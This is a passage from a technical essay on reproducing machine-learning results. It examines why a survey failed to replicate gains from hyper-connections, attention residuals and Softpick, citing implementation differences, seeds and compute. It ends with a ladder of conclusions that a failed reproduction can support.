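*Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (Luo, Cai and Hu, 2026) compared both designs with an ordinary transformer and with a new variant of attention residuals, which splits the query into several heads so that different sections of a vector can draw on different layers. All the models were dense. The team used two text datasets: a filtered mix with much science, code and synthetic text, and FineWeb-Edu, a set of educational web pages. The table shows the change in validation loss compared with the ordinary transformer, so negative numbers are better. Results on the mix come from one seed, and those on FineWeb-Edu are averages of three seeds with their standard deviation.

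| Text | Parameters | Hyper-connections | Attention residuals | Multi-head variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix | 100 million | −0.032 | −0.060 | −0.061 |
| Mix | 350 million | −0.066 | −0.121 | −0.149 |
| Mix | 1 billion | −0.086 | −0.134 | −0.140 |
| Web pages | 100 million | −0.031 ± 0.003 | −0.043 ± 0.003 | −0.045 ± 0.007 |
| Web pages | 350 million | −0.028 ± 0.009 | −0.005 ± 0.015 | −0.090 ± 0.004 |
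| Web pages | 1 billion | −0.016 ± 0.015 | +0.093 ± 0.049 | −0.071 ± 0.002 |

Hyper-connections beat the baseline in all six rows, though the gain at 1 billion parameters on web pages is within the noise. Attention residuals helped at every size on the mix. On web pages they clearly helped only the smallest model, and they made the largest one worse. Luo and colleagues call that result significant, but a t-test on the three pairs gives a p-value of 0.08. The loss was higher for all three seeds, by 0.04 to 0.16.

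The team's own variant looks more attractive if the original attention residuals are unreliable, which is a reason for some caution about the +0.093. The team has no such reason to make hyper-connections look better than the baseline, so that finding is more credible.

The same caution applies to other papers that propose competing designs, including *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026), *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) and *Multi-Gate Residuals* (2026). *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) instead describes a mixture-of-experts model that adopts the block version, with a learned scale added because it improved results. Adoption suggests that the developers found the design useful, but it is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

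The July comparison is also limited by its small amount of training data. Its two larger sizes trained on about 0.66 billion tokens (20,000 steps of 32 texts with 1,024 tokens each), while the survey's models trained on 23 billion. With three times as much training, the 1-billion-parameter model with attention residuals still did worse than the baseline, and the multi-head variant still did better.

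The models also trained for equal numbers of steps, which favours the slower designs. Even with optimized code, both kinds of attention residuals ran at 55% of the baseline's speed at 1 billion parameters. Luo and colleagues estimate that the baseline would need 1.7 times the compute to match the multi-head variant's loss at that size. The slower speed cancels that advantage (1.7 × 0.55 ≈ 0.94).

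### Whether the survey tested the published designs

In the case of hyper-connections, it did not. Zhao and colleagues openly describe their version as a lightweight one that acts only on the output side, because their training code did not give access to a part's input. Their description amounts to roughly this:

s ← (1 − β)s + βf(x)

x ← x + f(x) + αs

The second stream, s, is a running average of earlier outputs, and a small share of it flows back into the main stream, x. Each part still reads only x. This version omits the original's learned mixing of streams (a and R) and adds the running average.

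When Zhu and colleagues froze a and R at their starting values, the loss of the dense 1.2-billion-parameter model was 2.802, compared with 2.781 for the complete design and 2.811 for the baseline. Freezing the mixing removed about 70% of the gain, but the model was still no worse than the baseline. The survey's simplification can therefore explain a missing gain, but probably not a two-point drop. The running average is an obvious possible cause, though nobody has tested it separately. Either way, the survey's result is very weak evidence about hyper-connections as published.

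The survey's attention residuals are much closer to the original. Zhao and colleagues report checking their code line by line against the paper and rule out a coding error. But the version printed in their paper differs from the original in two ways. It divides each score w_l · norm(v_i) by √d, where d is the vector width, and it starts the queries at random values with a standard deviation of 0.02 instead of at zero.

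At the start of training, dividing the scores by √d makes the random values almost harmless. A normalized vector of width 2,048 has a length of about 45, so without the division, random queries would give scores with a standard deviation of 0.02 × 45 ≈ 0.9. Dividing by √d, also about 45, reduces this to 0.02, so the weights differ by only about 2%.

The division could do more damage later. With it, the same change in a query moves the scores one forty-fifth as much, and AdamW doesn't compensate, because its step size hardly depends on the size of the gradient. The model would therefore learn more slowly which layers to favour. Rerunning the model without the division would show whether this matters over 44,000 steps.

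The survey also tested the full version, whereas the 1.25-times claim concerns the block version. This difference is unlikely to matter. *Multi-Gate Residuals* compares the two versions at three sizes on about 10 billion tokens of web text, and at each size the full version's validation loss was either equal to the block version's or lower by at most 0.006.

### Initialization, text, recipe and size

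Initialization mattered in the July comparison. The runs on web pages started with random queries and did not divide the scores by √d. If the queries had the same initial spread as the other weights, the scores at 1 billion parameters had a standard deviation of about 0.7, enough to give some layers twice the typical weight. Luo and colleagues later repeated a 1-billion-parameter run with queries starting at zero, and the gap to the baseline shrank from +0.082 to +0.018.

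Most of the harm in that run therefore seems to come from a departure from the original design. This is not certain, because seeds vary widely and a longer set of runs, apparently with random queries, also gave +0.018. Initialization is an unlikely cause in the survey, because the weights there started almost equal.

The training text probably matters too. The 1-billion-parameter results on the two collections differ in initialization as well as text, so the gap between them in the table overstates the effect of the text. With queries initialized to zero and the same learning rate on both collections, the changes are −0.134 on the mix and +0.018 on web pages. This difference of about 0.15 is about three times the spread between seeds, though each number comes from a single run. The survey's text combined web pages, code, mathematics, encyclopedia articles and dialogue, so it is hard to say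 which of the two collections it resembles more.

The evidence for a problem with the learning rate is weaker. On web pages, Luo and colleagues tried three learning rates for each design. At the two larger sizes, attention residuals did best at 0.0005 and the other designs at 0.001. Even when each design used its best rate, attention residuals were 0.105 worse than the baseline at 1 billion parameters. The survey used 0.0003 for every design, so its rate was probably not too high.

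The rate of 0.0005 used on the mix may have favoured attention residuals over the baseline, but not by enough to account for a gain of 0.134, because on web pages that rate raised the 1-billion-parameter baseline's loss by only about 0.02.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that both designs may need larger models or mixture-of-experts models. They mistakenly attribute the original hyper-connections result to a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but the largest models in the original study had about 7 billion. One dense model that improved in that study had 1.2 billion parameters and 16 layers, fewer than the 24 layers in the survey. The July comparison also found gains for both designs in small dense models. So neither large size nor a mixture of experts can be necessary, although they may increase the gain.

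None of these causes seems large enough to explain the survey's result for attention residuals. If loss scales as compute^(−0.057), the exponent that Luo and colleagues cite from the Kimi Team, a 1.25-fold compute advantage should lower the loss by about 1.3% (1.25^(−0.057) ≈ 0.987), or about 0.03 from the survey's baseline of 2.489. The survey found a loss 0.33 higher. That increase is ten times the size of the claimed reduction and twice the increase for the worst seed in the July comparison. A bad seed is also an unlikely explanation, because accuracy dropped by a similar amount at 3 billion parameters.

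This pattern points more to a fault in the survey's version, or a bad interaction with its recipe, than to a gain that didn't carry over. The cause is still unknown, but the division by √d is the first thing to check.

### Softpick: a success with a different formula

A success can also come from the wrong formula. The survey's best result at 1.2 billion parameters was Softpick, a replacement for softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights. Because these weights are always positive and add up to one, attention heads with nothing useful to read often put a large weight on the first token, a habit called an attention sink. Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, proposed weights that can all be zero:

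weight_i = max(e^(x_i) − 1, 0) / Σ_j |e^(x_j) − 1|

Zhao and colleagues print this formula instead, where n is the number of tokens:

weight_i = max(softmax(x)_i − 1/n, 0)

The original formula gives zero weight to every token with a score of zero or less, so a head can give zero weight to all tokens. The survey's formula gives zero weight to tokens whose softmax weight is below average, so at least one token keeps some weight unless all the scores are equal.

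Suppose one relevant token has a score of 3 and 1,000 others have a score of −2. Softmax gives the relevant token a weight of 0.129, and the survey's formula gives it almost the same weight, 0.128. The original formula gives it only 0.022, because each score of −2 adds about 0.86 to the denominator.

The survey's formula is labelled the "rectified softmax" variant from the original paper, but it matches no variant there. The variant with the closest name removes negative scores before applying softmax, so its weights still add up to one. It also did worse than ordinary softmax, scoring 29% against 36% on LAMBADA.

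The results differ as well. Zuhri and colleagues found Softpick about equal to softmax at 340 million parameters but clearly worse at 1.8 billion, where training loss was 0.12 higher and LAMBADA accuracy fell from 49.4% to 43.5%. The survey describes the original tests as going only up to 340 million parameters, so it presents a gain as a replication even though Zuhri and colleagues did not find one at the nearest size they tested.

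Zuhri and colleagues suggest two reasons for the failure at 1.8 billion parameters. Relevant tokens may get too little weight in long texts, as in the example, and many heads may stay switched off (21% at the end of training, compared with 9% in the smaller model). The survey's formula should largely avoid both problems, which might explain its better result. The studies also used different texts and text lengths.

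If the survey's code matches its printed formula, the gain is evidence for a new variant worth testing separately. The gain does not confirm the original paper's main claims that Softpick removes attention sinks, avoids extreme values inside the model and often preserves more accuracy when the weights are stored in very few bits.

### A ladder of conclusions

A failed reproduction can support anything from a narrow conclusion about one program to a broad one about the original claim. Each conclusion in the table requires more evidence than the one above it.

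| Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| This code did not work here | Completed runs, a matched baseline and a measured noise floor |
| The published design did not work under this recipe | Evidence that the code is faithful, such as the same outputs as the inventors' code for the same weights and inputs |
| The design does not bring the claimed gain at this size and on this text | Separate tuning with equal budgets, and enough seeds for an interval that excludes the claimed gain |
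| The gain does not carry over to other settings | The same result at several sizes and on several kinds of text, preferably from more than one group |
| The original claim is false | A controlled comparison under the original conditions that shows no gain, and ideally an explanation of the published number |

The survey's result for hyper-connections belongs in the first row because the code implemented a different design. Its result for attention residuals also belongs there until someone tests the formula without the division.

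The July result for attention residuals on web pages is closer to the third row. The 95% interval for the change in loss at 1 billion parameters runs from −0.03 to +0.21. At that loss, a 1.25-fold compute advantage would mean a change of about −0.04, so the interval narrowly excludes the claimed gain. But those runs used random queries, and the version that starts at zero has not had the same three-seed test.

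Neither retest used the original conditions, so nothing here supports the last row for either design. Few groups could repeat a 48-billion-parameter run on 1.4 trillion tokens, but smaller mixture-of-experts models would test the compute claim more fairly than the survey's dense models did.

Before claiming more than the first row, the tester should send the inventors the formula, starting values, recipe and loss curves. Specific questions work best, such as whether the scores should be divided by √d. Narang and colleagues contacted inventors this way for their T5 survey. Zhao and colleagues describe no such exchange, although one message to Softpick's inventors would probably have revealed that the formulas differed.

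The inventors have an interest in the outcome, so their responses to a failed reproduction need testing too. The objection "It needs more tuning" is useful only if they name a setting to change. The tester can then try that setting, give the baseline the same extra tuning, and publish the results from before and after the change. If the inventors don't reply, the tester should report that and release the code so others can check whether it matches the published design.
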